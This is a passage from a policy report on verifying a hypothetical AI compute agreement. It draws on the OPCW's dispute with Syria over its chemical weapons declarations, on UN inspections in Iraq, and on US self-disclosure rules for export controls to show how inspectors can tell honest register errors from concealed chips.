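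The Director-General concluded that many of Syria's explanations for these results were "not scientifically or technically plausible". He put the details in a separate confidential report, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. He also concluded publicly that Syria's new information often changed its story considerably and sometimes contradicted what it had said before, a problem that anyone can understand without knowing chemistry. An honest party may revise its account as it searches its files, but its revisions should start to agree with one another and the list of open questions should shrink, whereas Syria's list had grown steadily.

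Another issue concerned the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a state institute. Syria had declared parts of it under the articles on permitted activities and on protection against chemical weapons. In 2016 the OPCW found enough evidence that Syria should also have declared the relevant parts under Article III, which covers chemical weapons themselves. Syria later declared the centre as a research facility. The dispute resembled one over a relabelled computing cluster, because the OPCW knew the institute existed but disagreed with Syria about its purpose. Inspectors at the centre's sites also detected a chemical on one of the convention's control lists, and the matter was still open in 2023.

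A third issue was that the OPCW could not verify the quantity of weapons Syria had destroyed or used up before it joined the convention. In 2023 it still did not know the fate of several hundred tonnes of agents and precursors and several thousand large munitions. These gaps are weaker evidence of concealment, because a government with poor records could be unable to account for old weapons without hiding anything. A party that had scrapped old chips before an AI agreement began could have the same problem.

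### From amendments to suspension

Member states acted mainly on evidence that Syria was still using chemical weapons; the amendments alone did not lead to sanctions. OPCW investigators confirmed 14 cases of chlorine use, three of sulfur mustard and three of sarin, and later inquiries attributed several attacks to Syrian forces. In 2018 the Conference concluded that Syria's use of chemical weapons showed "by direct implication" that it had not declared and destroyed them all. This argument is strong because it does not depend on anyone's record-keeping. An AI inspectorate could make a similar argument if a party released a model that must have taken more compute to train than the party had declared.

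In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in 2017, declare all its remaining weapons and resolve every outstanding issue. Syria did none of this. In April 2021, seven years after the assessment team began work, the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. Newsday reported that no member had faced such a sanction before.

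Syria did not become more cooperative after the suspension. From April 2021, it refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, which blocked the next round of consultations. In 2022 it agreed to settle some issues by sending documents, but by September 2023 it had sent nothing that could help resolve them.

Al-Bab (2021) describes another dispute, over al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site that Syria had declared as a former production plant. One of the open issues concerned this site. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit it a month earlier. A party can't be blamed for another country's attack, but waiting a month to report it would give the party time to remove evidence and claim the attack destroyed it. An AI agreement could require parties to report damage to a data centre within a day and leave the debris in place for inspectors.

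### What inspectors found after the government fell

In March 2025 a UN official told the Security Council that the OPCW now considered it "undeniable" that the old government had not declared its whole programme (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2025). The OPCW had information on more than 100 suspect locations besides the 26 Syria had declared. The new authorities wanted to help but told the OPCW they did not know what their predecessors had left out.

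By November 2025, inspectors had visited 19 locations, 15 of them undeclared, and collected over 6,000 documents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). Seven of the 26 issues had been closed. The OPCW's monthly report of 24 May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), still listed seven as closed, but the physical evidence was much stronger by then. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents, and at least four of the sites visited seemed to be places that Syria should have declared. That month, inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents.

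Syria amended its declaration again in June to add a production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a September Security Council meeting. In August the OPCW checked that inventories matched the recent declarations and verified the destruction of 42 bombs. In early November a team identified what it believed to be more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

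The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Abdulghany 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Under the 2021 decision, Syria first had to complete everything the Council had demanded in 2020, and in May the OPCW had reported that Syria had done none of this. But in November 2025 the Conference had authorised the Council to decide in light of "any progress made". Restoring the rights seems reasonable, since the new government had not hidden the weapons and was helping to find them, but it meant abandoning the original condition. An AI agreement could avoid this by making the end of a suspension depend on present cooperation instead of answers to every old question.

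### What the finds confirm and leave open

The finds confirm the OPCW's main doubt, that the declaration left out real weapons. They do not by themselves prove that Syria intended to deceive, because an army at war could lose track of a few dozen bombs. Britain, however, called them further proof of an attempt "to actively deceive the international community", according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

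The documents are better evidence of deception. The old government had said for years that records often did not exist or could not be obtained. By October 2026 its successor had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to the state news agency report *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). Many of these may not be papers that the assessment team had asked for, but it is hard to believe that officials with archives of this size could find so little.

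The finds do not account for the several hundred tonnes of agents and precursors. The United States described the bombs and rockets awaiting destruction as empty, so they provide little evidence of how much agent Syria once had or what happened to it. France said the discovery was only beginning to show the extent of the hidden programme.

Russia told the Security Council in September that OPCW staff had politicised the matter and dragged it out for more than ten years. But the old government had caused much of the delay itself by refusing a visa. A growing list of issues does not prove that a party is lying, because a team ordered to look for gaps will tend to find more the longer it looks, but in this case the undeclared munitions were real.

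### Telling error from concealment

Syria's record suggests several things to look for when a party keeps correcting its declaration.

| What to ask | Points towards error | Points towards concealment | Syria before 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the gaps? | The party finds some itself | Inspectors find them all | The OPCW attributed the first 17 amendments to its own staff's work |
| How far do corrections go? | The party looks for similar mistakes elsewhere | The party admits only what inspectors can show | Syria added agents after consultations and sampling |
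| Whom do the errors favour? | Some make the party look worse | All hide something useful | The additions that the OPCW lists were all things Syria had left out |
| Do records appear on request? | Yes, even if late | No, or only after inspectors find copies | Syria said many did not exist or were unobtainable |
| Does the story settle down? | New details fit the old ones | New details contradict the old ones | The story often changed considerably |

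None of these is reliable alone. Inspectors search for omissions, so they will find more omissions than overstatements even if the party is honest. A careless party may also need inspectors to point out most of its mistakes.

Slow replies can also be mistaken for a refusal to cooperate. In October 2025 the OPCW asked the new Syrian authorities for documents and interviews. By late November it had received only a few of the requested pages and had been given no interviews, but in January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents. An inspector judging them in November might have concluded that they were as uncooperative as the old government.

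In early 2026 the OPCW reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area. The army opened an investigation, and the new government sent the OPCW its preliminary findings and promised to keep it informed. The loss was potentially serious, but the government acted as if it also wanted to find the cylinders.

### Five amendments to a chip register

Two hypothetical parties each amend their chip registers five times in 14 months. Both end up adding a net 4,500 chips.

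| Amendment | Party A | Who found the error | Party B | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4,000 | Party A's own recount | +300 | Inspectors' scan |
| 2 | −600 | Party A's own recount | +700 | A supplier's sales records |
| 3 | +900 | Inspectors' scan | +500 | Inspectors' scan |
| 4 | +150 | Party A's own recount | +1,200 | Power readings from an unregistered building |
| 5 | +50 | Inspectors' scan | +1,800 | A whistleblower |

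Each addition to Party A's register is smaller than the one before, so the register is converging on an accurate record. Its second amendment removes a duplicate entry for one delivery, a clerk's mistake that gave Party A no advantage. Party B's last two corrections are its largest, and it found none of the errors itself.

All five of Party B's errors omitted chips. If honest errors were equally likely to omit chips or add nonexistent ones, all five would be omissions about 3% of the time (one in 32). But people forget things more often than they invent them. If four out of five honest errors were omissions, all five would be omissions about 33% of the time, so the direction of the errors is only weak evidence of a violation.

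It matters more that Party B never found an error first. Suppose that an honest party finds half of its errors before anyone else does, and that a party hiding chips discloses a tenth of them to seem honest. A run of five errors found by others would then be more likely from the dishonest party by a factor of

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.5^5} \approx 19$$

If inspectors started out thinking that one party in 20 was hiding chips, they should now put the probability that Party B is hiding chips at about 50%. After three amendments, it would have been about 23%. These percentages are illustrative and assume that the errors are independent. If all five errors came from one faulty database, they would count as little more than a single error. Inspectors should also check for a common cause before multiplying in a further factor for missing records, because a party with bad records will also be slow to find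 its own mistakes.

A party could also exploit the test by disclosing small errors to protect a large secret, so inspectors should give little credit for disclosures that do the party no harm. Party A's first amendment deserves more credit because it revealed 4,000 chips that inspectors had not noticed.

A 50% chance of concealment justifies a much more thorough inspection, but it is far from proof. An agreement should not treat any fixed number of amendments as an automatic violation. If five amendments counted as a violation, a party that had already filed four would have a strong reason not to report its next mistake.

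A better rule would require a party to explain every correction that inspectors prompt. The party would say why the chips were missing from the register, search for others missing for the same reason, and certify that it had done so. Party B might say after the first scan that a supplier had been late in sending serial numbers, and certify that it had checked every other delivery from that supplier. If sales records then revealed 700 more unregistered chips from the same supplier, the second omission would be much harder to excuse than the first, and inspectors could treat it as an anomaly. They would still have to consider that the search might have been incompetent. They should then do their own recount of the chips at Party B's sites, starting with that supplier's deliveries.

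Some leniency makes sense in the first few months, when every party will be correcting a register it compiled in a hurry. But inspectors should still find out what the unregistered chips were doing, even when the party is as open as Party A. If Party A's 4,000 chips were H100s, they could have completed a banned training run in under three days.

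## Missing records and the burden of proof: Iraq

In Syria, the weapons that inspectors suspected turned out to exist. Suspicions about Iraq were only sometimes right. An unexplained gap in Iraq's accounts helped UN inspectors uncover a biological weapons programme in 1995, but similar gaps helped persuade governments in 2003 that Iraq was hiding weapons it no longer had.

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. The inspectors belonged to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM).

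### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq told UNSCOM that it had never had biological weapons, only a small research programme that employed ten people. But in 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to identify infections, but it can also be used to produce anthrax for weapons.

Iraq said the medium was for hospitals and that someone had ordered too much by mistake. UNSCOM compared this explanation with what hospitals need, and the United Nations (1995) reported the results that April. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them almost two centuries, although the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals buy packs of a kilogram or less because an opened pack soon spoils.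 The order did not include the types that Iraqi hospitals used most, and the types that arrived were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying its usual small packs.

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed it all after the war, along with the paperwork. It claimed to have sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. It had not resupplied the hospitals that lost their stock, even though it had plenty of the same medium in good condition. Iraq also produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

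Nobody could have disproved the riot explanation, so inspectors who asked only about the missing 17 tonnes might have got no further. The comparison with hospital use did not depend on what had happened to those 17 tonnes. The hospital story would still have been false if UNSCOM had found all 39 tonnes in a warehouse.

UNSCOM reported a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the medium to make weapons, but did not claim to have proved it. Its other evidence included a supposed animal-feed plant with air filters suited to work on infectious agents. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing medium. In August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes,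 fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

Iraq made its first admission partly because it wanted the Security Council to lift its trade sanctions. In May it had offered to discuss biological weapons if sanctions relief looked likely. UNSCOM's growth medium comparison had also made Iraq's earlier account very hard to maintain.

UNSCOM was too trusting elsewhere. In its report of 20 June 1995, summarized by the UN in *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, it judged that the remaining gaps in Iraq's missile and chemical accounts did not fit a pattern of concealment. By October it had found deliberate deception in both fields. Iraq had claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 but had destroyed only 83. It had added the other six to the count to hide secret tests and its efforts to build its own missiles.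 It had also made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale, although it had admitted only to laboratory work.

### Weapons destroyed without records

The false missile count was possible because Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present, in violation of the Security Council's order, and did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. Iraq said that the order to destroy its biological weapons had been given orally, and none of its representatives could recall the date. Iraq also said that it had destroyed all its documents on the banned programmes, but in August 1995 inspectors found more than half a million pages in a locked chicken house on Hussein Kamel's farm.

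UNSCOM dug up fragments that confirmed some of the destruction but could not establish how much Iraq had destroyed. The United Nations (1999) reported that UNSCOM could not draw up a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm basis for either side of the balance. UNSCOM also could not account for 550 shells filled with mustard agent and about 16,000 unfilled chemical munitions. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, attributes this mainly to the unsupervised destruction.

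Inspectors left Iraq in late 1998. A successor body, UNMOVIC, resumed the work in November 2002 and soon added to the list. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in February 2003 that an Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He cautioned in his statement that "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but did not exclude the possibility. The US government did conclude that Iraq had such weapons, and used that claim to justify its invasion the next month, according to RFE/RL.

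After the invasion, a US-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. Its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The team found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It could not examine all of Iraq's enormous stocks of ordinary ammunition, so it concentrated on the most likely sites. According to the group's *Biological Warfare* volume, Iraq had apparently destroyed its biological weapons and probably its bulk agent, but the team could not fully document this, and one official had kept some bacterial samples until 2003. Salon (2004) reported that Tony Blair, the British prime minister, accepted that there had been no stockpiles ready to deploy.

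### From "unaccounted for" to "concealed"

The argument that Iraq was hiding weapons can be set out in five steps:

1. Iraq once had a certain quantity of weapons.
2. It cannot show that it used or destroyed all of them.
3. So it still has the rest.
4. The rest still work.
5. Iraq knows where they are and is hiding them.

Step 2 was true, but each of the others could fail.

The 1,000 tonnes are an example of how step 1 can go wrong. An Iraqi air force document implied that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Iraq replied that an officer had compiled the document in 1995 without figures from three airbases, whose records had been destroyed in 1991. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated two weeks before the invasion, lists this explanation as still under review. If it was correct, Iraq had dropped the bombs on Iran in the 1980s,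 and the discrepancy came from incomplete records rather than hidden bombs.

Step 3 is the weakest, as the missing anthrax shows. Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres and that in July and August 1991, at its main plant, Al Hakam, it had destroyed whatever it had not put into weapons. UNMOVIC thought Iraq had made about 7,000 litres more. It also estimated that Iraq had stored some 10,000 litres away from Al Hakam during the war, and doubted that Iraq would have brought this back while it was cleaning the plant before inspectors arrived. UNMOVIC therefore saw a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived the declared destruction and might still exist.

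Most of this reasoning seems to have been sound. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, Iraq probably made thousands of litres that it never declared, and its staff dumped anthrax in several places they kept secret. One was near a presidential palace, among the barracks of an elite guard force. The scientists had deactivated that anthrax first, but they were afraid to tell the regime where they had put it. The Washington Times (2005) reported that their leader, Rihab Taha, denied for years that the missing anthrax had ever existed.

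Iraq's account was false, as UNMOVIC believed, but the anthrax was almost certainly gone. The Survey Group saw "only a very small chance" that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003. UNMOVIC had good evidence that Iraq did not destroy the anthrax at Al Hakam, but no evidence that Iraq had not destroyed it somewhere else.

Step 4 depends on the weapon. UNMOVIC expected any botulinum toxin from 1991 to be inactive by 2003, and Iraq's sarin, a nerve agent, usually became unusably impure within a year. Mustard agent was still highly pure after 12 years, so the 550 missing shells were a more reasonable worry. Chips are more like mustard agent. A stored chip loses value as faster models appear, but it can still be switched on years later.

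A government can lose track of weapons. In January 2003 inspectors found 12 empty chemical warheads for rockets in a storehouse, and Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. The Iraq Inquiry recounts that Blix told the Security Council this might be true, or the warheads might be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". A British assessment of warheads found after the invasion allowed that poor accounting or loss might explain them. The Iraq Survey Group heard inconsistent accounts of the 550 shells, so they remain unexplained.

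### Who has to prove what

UNMOVIC wrote that "the onus is clearly on Iraq" to show that its declarations were correct. Such a rule makes sense because a government controls its own sites, staff and archives, whereas inspectors can never search a whole country well enough to prove that something is absent. If inspectors had to prove guilt, a party would also gain by shredding its records. Iraq could have kept repeating its account of the riots and demanded that UNSCOM disprove it.

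But a party that has neither the weapons nor the records may be unable to prove its innocence. UNMOVIC asked Iraq to hand over its remaining anthrax or provide evidence that it had been destroyed. If the anthrax was gone and nobody had recorded what happened to it, Iraq had nothing to hand over and might be unable to provide the evidence, however hard it tried.

UNMOVIC tried to make the burden of proof manageable. For every open issue, it listed what Iraq could do to help settle it, partly to protect Iraq from changing demands. Iraq could use physical evidence and interviews in place of documents. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq was excavating a site in March 2003 to help establish how much it had destroyed there in 1991. The invasion began before this work could settle much. The work might have failed anyway, because the scientists who knew where the rest of the anthrax had gone were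 still lying about it.

An AI agreement could divide the burden of proof. The party would have to explain any gap between its declared and observed compute and produce whatever evidence an honest operator should have. If it failed, inspectors could demand more access and refuse to confirm its declaration, and the political body might act under a clause like the IAEA's paragraph 19. The inspectorate would still need positive evidence before it reported that hidden chips existed. A burden of proof only determines who bears the consequences when evidence is lacking, so a party's failure to meet it would not show that the chips exist. Governments in 2003 largely ignored this distinction when they treated Iraq's failure to prove it had disarmed as proof that it still had banned weapons.

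Some doubt will remain under any rule. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the result of a technical calculation. In Daley's proposed AI agreement, the parties would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. That would at least prevent a government from lowering its standard of proof once it wanted to act.

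### The same gap from two parties

Two governments can look at the same gap and honestly disagree about it, because they began with different degrees of suspicion. Suppose that a party hiding chips would leave a certain gap in its records 90% of the time, and that an honest party with patchy records would leave the same gap 30% of the time. If *p* is the probability of cheating before anyone noticed the gap, the probability afterwards is

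$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)}$$

The gap raises the probability of cheating from 5% to 14% for a party that seemed 5% likely to cheat, and from 50% to 75% for one that seemed 50% likely. It is equally strong evidence in both cases because it triples the odds of cheating, so the results differ only because of the earlier suspicion.

The result also depends heavily on how often honest parties leave such gaps.

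| How often an honest party would leave this gap | Party first thought 5% likely to cheat | Party first thought 50% likely to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (nobody had to keep records) | 5% | 50% |
| 30% (patchy records) | 14% | 75% |
| 5% (strict record-keeping rules) | 49% | 95% |

These figures are illustrative, but an inspectorate could estimate the first column from experience, such as the gaps it finds in the early months of an agreement. It should publish that estimate and let each government set its own starting suspicion. Governments would still disagree, but they would know that the disagreement came from their different starting suspicions.

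Iraq in 2003 was probably close to the top row. UNSCOM had dug up the remains of weapons that Iraq had destroyed without proper records, so inspectors would have expected large gaps whether or not Iraq had kept any weapons. Most of the confidence that it was hiding weapons must have come from its earlier lies, intelligence reports and its long history of making such weapons.

Searches that find nothing should reduce suspicion. If inspectors have an even chance of finding hidden chips and find none, a 75% probability that chips are hidden falls to 60%. A second independent search that also found nothing would lower it to about 43%. By February 2003 UNMOVIC had found no banned chemical or biological weapons in Iraq except a few empty munitions. Anyone who assumed that Iraq was good at hiding weapons could dismiss this result, but under that assumption no search could have counted in Iraq's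 favour.

An unsupported explanation should lower suspicion only if an honest party is more likely to give it than a cheat. A party that has fabricated documents will probably say whatever it needs to, so inspectors should give its word almost no weight and look for evidence it could not have made. However, they should count the deceit only once. If earlier lies are why they put the initial probability of a violation at 50% instead of 5%, they should not also treat the gap as stronger evidence because the party has lied. Inspectors also can't tell from a lie alone what the liar is trying to protect, since the Iraqi scientists who lied about the anthrax were afraid of their own government.

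### Chips scrapped before anyone kept records

Suppose suppliers' records show that a party's companies bought 40,000 A100s before an AI agreement existed, but the party's first register lists only 31,000. The party says its companies scrapped the other 9,000 before the agreement required records.

The gap is big enough to matter, because 9,000 A100s at 40% of their rated speed could complete a banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about ten days. But it is weak evidence of cheating. Iraq violated a Security Council order by destroying its weapons without supervision, whereas a company that crushed its old chips before the agreement broke no rule. Many honest companies would have kept no proof, so the top row of the table applies, and the gap alone should barely raise the estimated probability of cheating.

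Inspectors can still test the explanation as UNSCOM tested the story about hospitals.

| What made Iraq's hospital story implausible | A similar sign in a story about scrapped chips |
|---|---|
| Far more medium than hospitals could use | Far more chips scrapped than age and failures would explain |
| Drums too large for hospital laboratories | Newer chips scrapped while older ones stayed in use |
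| Regular purchases of hospital medium continued | The company kept buying the same model while scrapping it |
| Losses only in places where riots had destroyed the paperwork | Losses only at sites that have no records |
| "Recreated" delivery documents | Scrapping certificates written after inspectors asked |

Inspectors can also consider what the chips were worth. At second-hand prices in March 2026, 9,000 working A100s were worth about $17 million, so a company that crushed them would need to explain why it had not sold them. Electricity bills should show a drop when the chips left, unless the company replaced them. Recycling firms may have kept invoices, and former employees may remember the work. A company that reconstructs a lost record from such sources should label it as a reconstruction, because inspectors who find out on their own will reasonably suspect forgery.

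If none of this settles the matter, inspectors can often get the chips' serial numbers from suppliers, an advantage UNSCOM did not have with anthrax. The inspectorate could list the 9,000 chips as unverified and circulate their serial numbers to every site and repair centre. A chip found in a dealer's warehouse might only have been resold by a recycler, but several found running in an undeclared building would be strong evidence that the party's account was false. Until such evidence appeared, the inspectorate would record the discrepancy as unresolved, not as a violation.

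This leniency would tempt a party to hide chips just before the agreement took effect and claim to have scrapped them. Negotiators could reduce the risk by requiring records from the day of signature, because the parties would then know what was coming but would not yet have filed their registers. Once the agreement was in force, requiring parties to keep failed chips until inspectors had seen them would make honest gaps much rarer. The bottom row of the probability table would then apply, and the same 9,000 missing chips would raise an initial suspicion of 5% to about 49%.

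## Voluntary disclosure of one's own errors

Inspectors can trace missing chips much more easily if the party reports the loss as soon as it notices, while the delivery notes still exist and staff remember what they did. But a party will keep quiet if it expects other governments to treat an honest report as an admission of a violation.

Similarly, US officials who enforce sanctions and export controls cannot check every shipment, so they offer companies lower penalties for voluntary self-disclosure, which means reporting their own violations before the authorities learn of them.

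### Penalties for breaking US sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces US economic sanctions. Under OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), the starting penalty depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case was "egregious", meaning particularly serious. In judging whether a case is egregious, OFAC puts most weight on whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew.

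For most sanctions, the maximum penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) put the fixed sum at $377,700. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that agencies kept their 2025 amounts for 2026 because they lacked the inflation figure they needed after a government shutdown.

| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
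|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | A scheduled amount that rises with the transaction's value, up to $377,700 |
| **Egregious** | Half the maximum penalty | The maximum penalty |

Since OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022), the penalty for every transaction of $200,000 or more has started at the maximum scheduled amount.

Suppose a company sells $300,000 worth of servers to a buyer under sanctions. The maximum penalty would be twice the value of the sale, or $600,000. If a clerk had overlooked the buyer's name on a list, the starting penalty would be $150,000 if the company reported the sale and $377,700 if it did not. If managers had knowingly approved the sale, the starting penalty would be $300,000 if the company reported it and $600,000 if it did not.

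OFAC then adjusts the starting penalty. A company that did not disclose but cooperated substantially usually gets a 25–40% reduction, which would lower the $377,700 to between $226,620 and $283,275. Even the lower figure is about 50% more than the starting penalty would have been if the company had reported the clerk's mistake itself.

### Disclosure rules for exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods, including advanced AI chips. A company that finds a significant violation should notify BIS as soon as possible and send a full account within 180 days. BIS recommends reviewing up to five years of past exports. If the account arrives on time, BIS dates the whole disclosure from the first notice, even for violations the company found later, so the company has no reason to delay that notice until it understands everything.

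BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* describes a simpler process for minor or technical violations, which it defines as those with no aggravating factors. Examples are trivial filing errors, records lost in a flood, and the use of one licence exception when another would have applied. A company can list a quarter's mistakes in a spreadsheet and skip the five-year review. BIS replies within 60 days with a warning letter or a no-action letter. If officials suspect a more serious violation, they can demand the full account.

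BIS introduced this route in 2022 and wrote it into its regulations in September 2024. The rule that did this, BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), also removed the caps on starting penalties in non-egregious cases. Under the old caps, the starting penalty for a violation involving a $100 million transaction was at most $125,000 if the company disclosed it and $250,000 if it did not. The limits are now half the transaction's value with disclosure and the full value without it, so disclosure could reduce the starting penalty by $50 million instead of $125,000. The Treasury still has similar caps, so its discount for disclosure is almost worthless for a very large sale unless the case is egregious.

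Under the rule, BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can raise the penalty up to the legal maximum. Previously, a company that hid a violation only gave up its discount. BIS reasons that silence can prevent the government from limiting the damage. The factor covers only violations a company has already uncovered, so managers might prefer not to look. BIS partly offsets this by considering whether managers had reason to know and how good the company's compliance programme was.

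The evidence on whether these changes worked is mixed. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, the lighter route had made no material difference to the number of disclosures by April 2023. That month BIS announced that it would count a company's failure to disclose a violation against it. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* cites an 80% rise in disclosures of serious violations in fiscal year 2023, while the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that BIS credits its policy changes with a rise of nearly 30%. Neither figure isolates the effect of the policy changes, because the United States had also tightened its controls on Russia and on advanced chips in 2022, which gave companies more rules to break.

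### Changes in 2025 and 2026

BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* shows that the 2024 penalty rules were still in force in August 2026. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It did not amend the rules on disclosure or penalties, but data-centre operators had more violations to look for as a result.

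Criminal enforcement has become more lenient towards companies that report their own violations. Under a Justice Department policy of March 2026, prosecutors presume that they will decline to prosecute a company that does so, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. According to the law firm Steptoe, the earlier presumption for export and sanctions cases was a non-prosecution agreement, which is less favourable to the company.

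Civil enforcement has become tougher. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) describes rising penalties and a slowdown in government training for exporters. The Department of Commerce (2026) reported that the president's 2026 budget requested 123% more funding for export enforcement. If Congress provides the money, the chance of detection should rise.

### Recent chip cases

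In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million because two subsidiaries had sold sensors and software to Huawei, a Chinese technology company, without the required licences. The shipments ran from September 2020 to September 2024 (Evertiq, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei*, 2026). Bosch had disclosed the violations, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the penalty equalled half the value of the exports, which is normally the highest starting penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses for a disclosed violation that is not egregious. If BIS had discovered the sales itself, the starting penalty could have been twice as high.

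Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, settled for $252.5 million in February 2026. Long (2026), in *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?*, lists it as a company that had not disclosed and contrasts it with the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, which disclosed and paid $500,000 in 2024. The first penalty is about 500 times the second, but Long cautions that the violations differed in seriousness, so the ratio does not measure the value of disclosure.

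Disclosure does not guarantee leniency. Exyte, which builds chip factories, disclosed its violations and still paid $1.5 million, according to Mondaq (2026). The maximum penalty was about $5.7 million. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) thinks disclosure probably helped Exyte keep its export privileges, but sees BIS's decision to charge the company at all as a sign of strictness, because the goods were in the least sensitive category. Another firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, warns that if officials penalise disclosures more aggressively, companies may deal with violations internally instead of reporting them.

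### When disclosure pays

Let *C* be the expected cost of disclosing a violation, *p* the chance that the authorities would otherwise find it, and *F* the penalty for having concealed it. Disclosing pays when

$$C < pF$$

If disclosure halves the penalty, disclosing is cheaper on average only if the chance of detection is above 50%. Suppose the chance is 10% and the penalty for concealment is $100 million. Disclosing would cost $50 million, while keeping quiet would cost $10 million on average. The discount would have to exceed 90% to make disclosure cheaper. A discount therefore achieves little where detection is unlikely, although a very cautious company might disclose anyway to avoid risking the full penalty.

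Officials can also raise the penalty for concealment. For the company in the sanctions example that overlooked a buyer's name, disclosure lowers the expected penalty if the chance of detection is above about 40% ($150,000 divided by $377,700). If hiding the mistake made the case egregious, the penalty for concealment would rise to $600,000 and that threshold would fall to 25%.

Harsh treatment of honest reports discourages disclosure. If the fine for a disclosed error were 80% of the fine for a concealed one, disclosing would lower a company's expected fine only if detection was more than 80% likely. Unpredictable treatment also discourages disclosure, because a company has to allow for a bad outcome, and BIS gives companies no enforceable right to leniency. Companies that disclose also face legal fees, bad publicity and the risk that investigators find something else. For a trivial mistake,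 these burdens can outweigh any likely fine, so there is good reason to offer a short disclosure form for such mistakes.

A company that broke the rules deliberately may also have to give up a benefit, *B*, such as future sales to the forbidden customer. It will disclose only if

$$C + B < pF$$

Leniency therefore works best on honest mistakes, where *B* is usually close to zero.

For an AI agreement, the chance of detection would vary enormously with the type of error. At the hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, one inspection would give these results:

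| Undisclosed error | Chance that inspectors find it | Disclosure pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 500 missing chips, 460 random checks | 90% | 90% of the penalty for concealment |
| 500 missing chips, 139 random checks | 50% | 50% |
| 16 missing chips, 460 random checks | 7% | 7% |
| One banned training run, monthly power test | Under 2% | 2% |

Repeated inspections would help detect missing chips. Twelve fresh samples of 460 chips would have a 59% chance of finding a 16-chip shortage that lasted all year. But repeated inspections would not help detect a training run that had already finished. Until inspectors can measure compute use more accurately, an operator that discovers an unlogged job will have little reason to report it unless reporting would do the operator almost no harm.

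### What a state could gain

An inspectorate probably could not fine a major power. Instead, a government caught concealing an error could face more intrusive inspections or lose its annual confirmation or voting rights, and other parties could stop limiting their own AI development. These consequences depend partly on politics, so they are harder to predict than a fine. Disclosure is also riskier for a state than for a company, because it could reveal a sensitive site or give a rival something to exploit. Leniency is still possible. The IAEA's Board made no finding of noncompliance against South Korea after the country reported its own undeclared nuclear experiments.

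An agreement could adapt the Treasury's table by replacing fines with inspections and rights:

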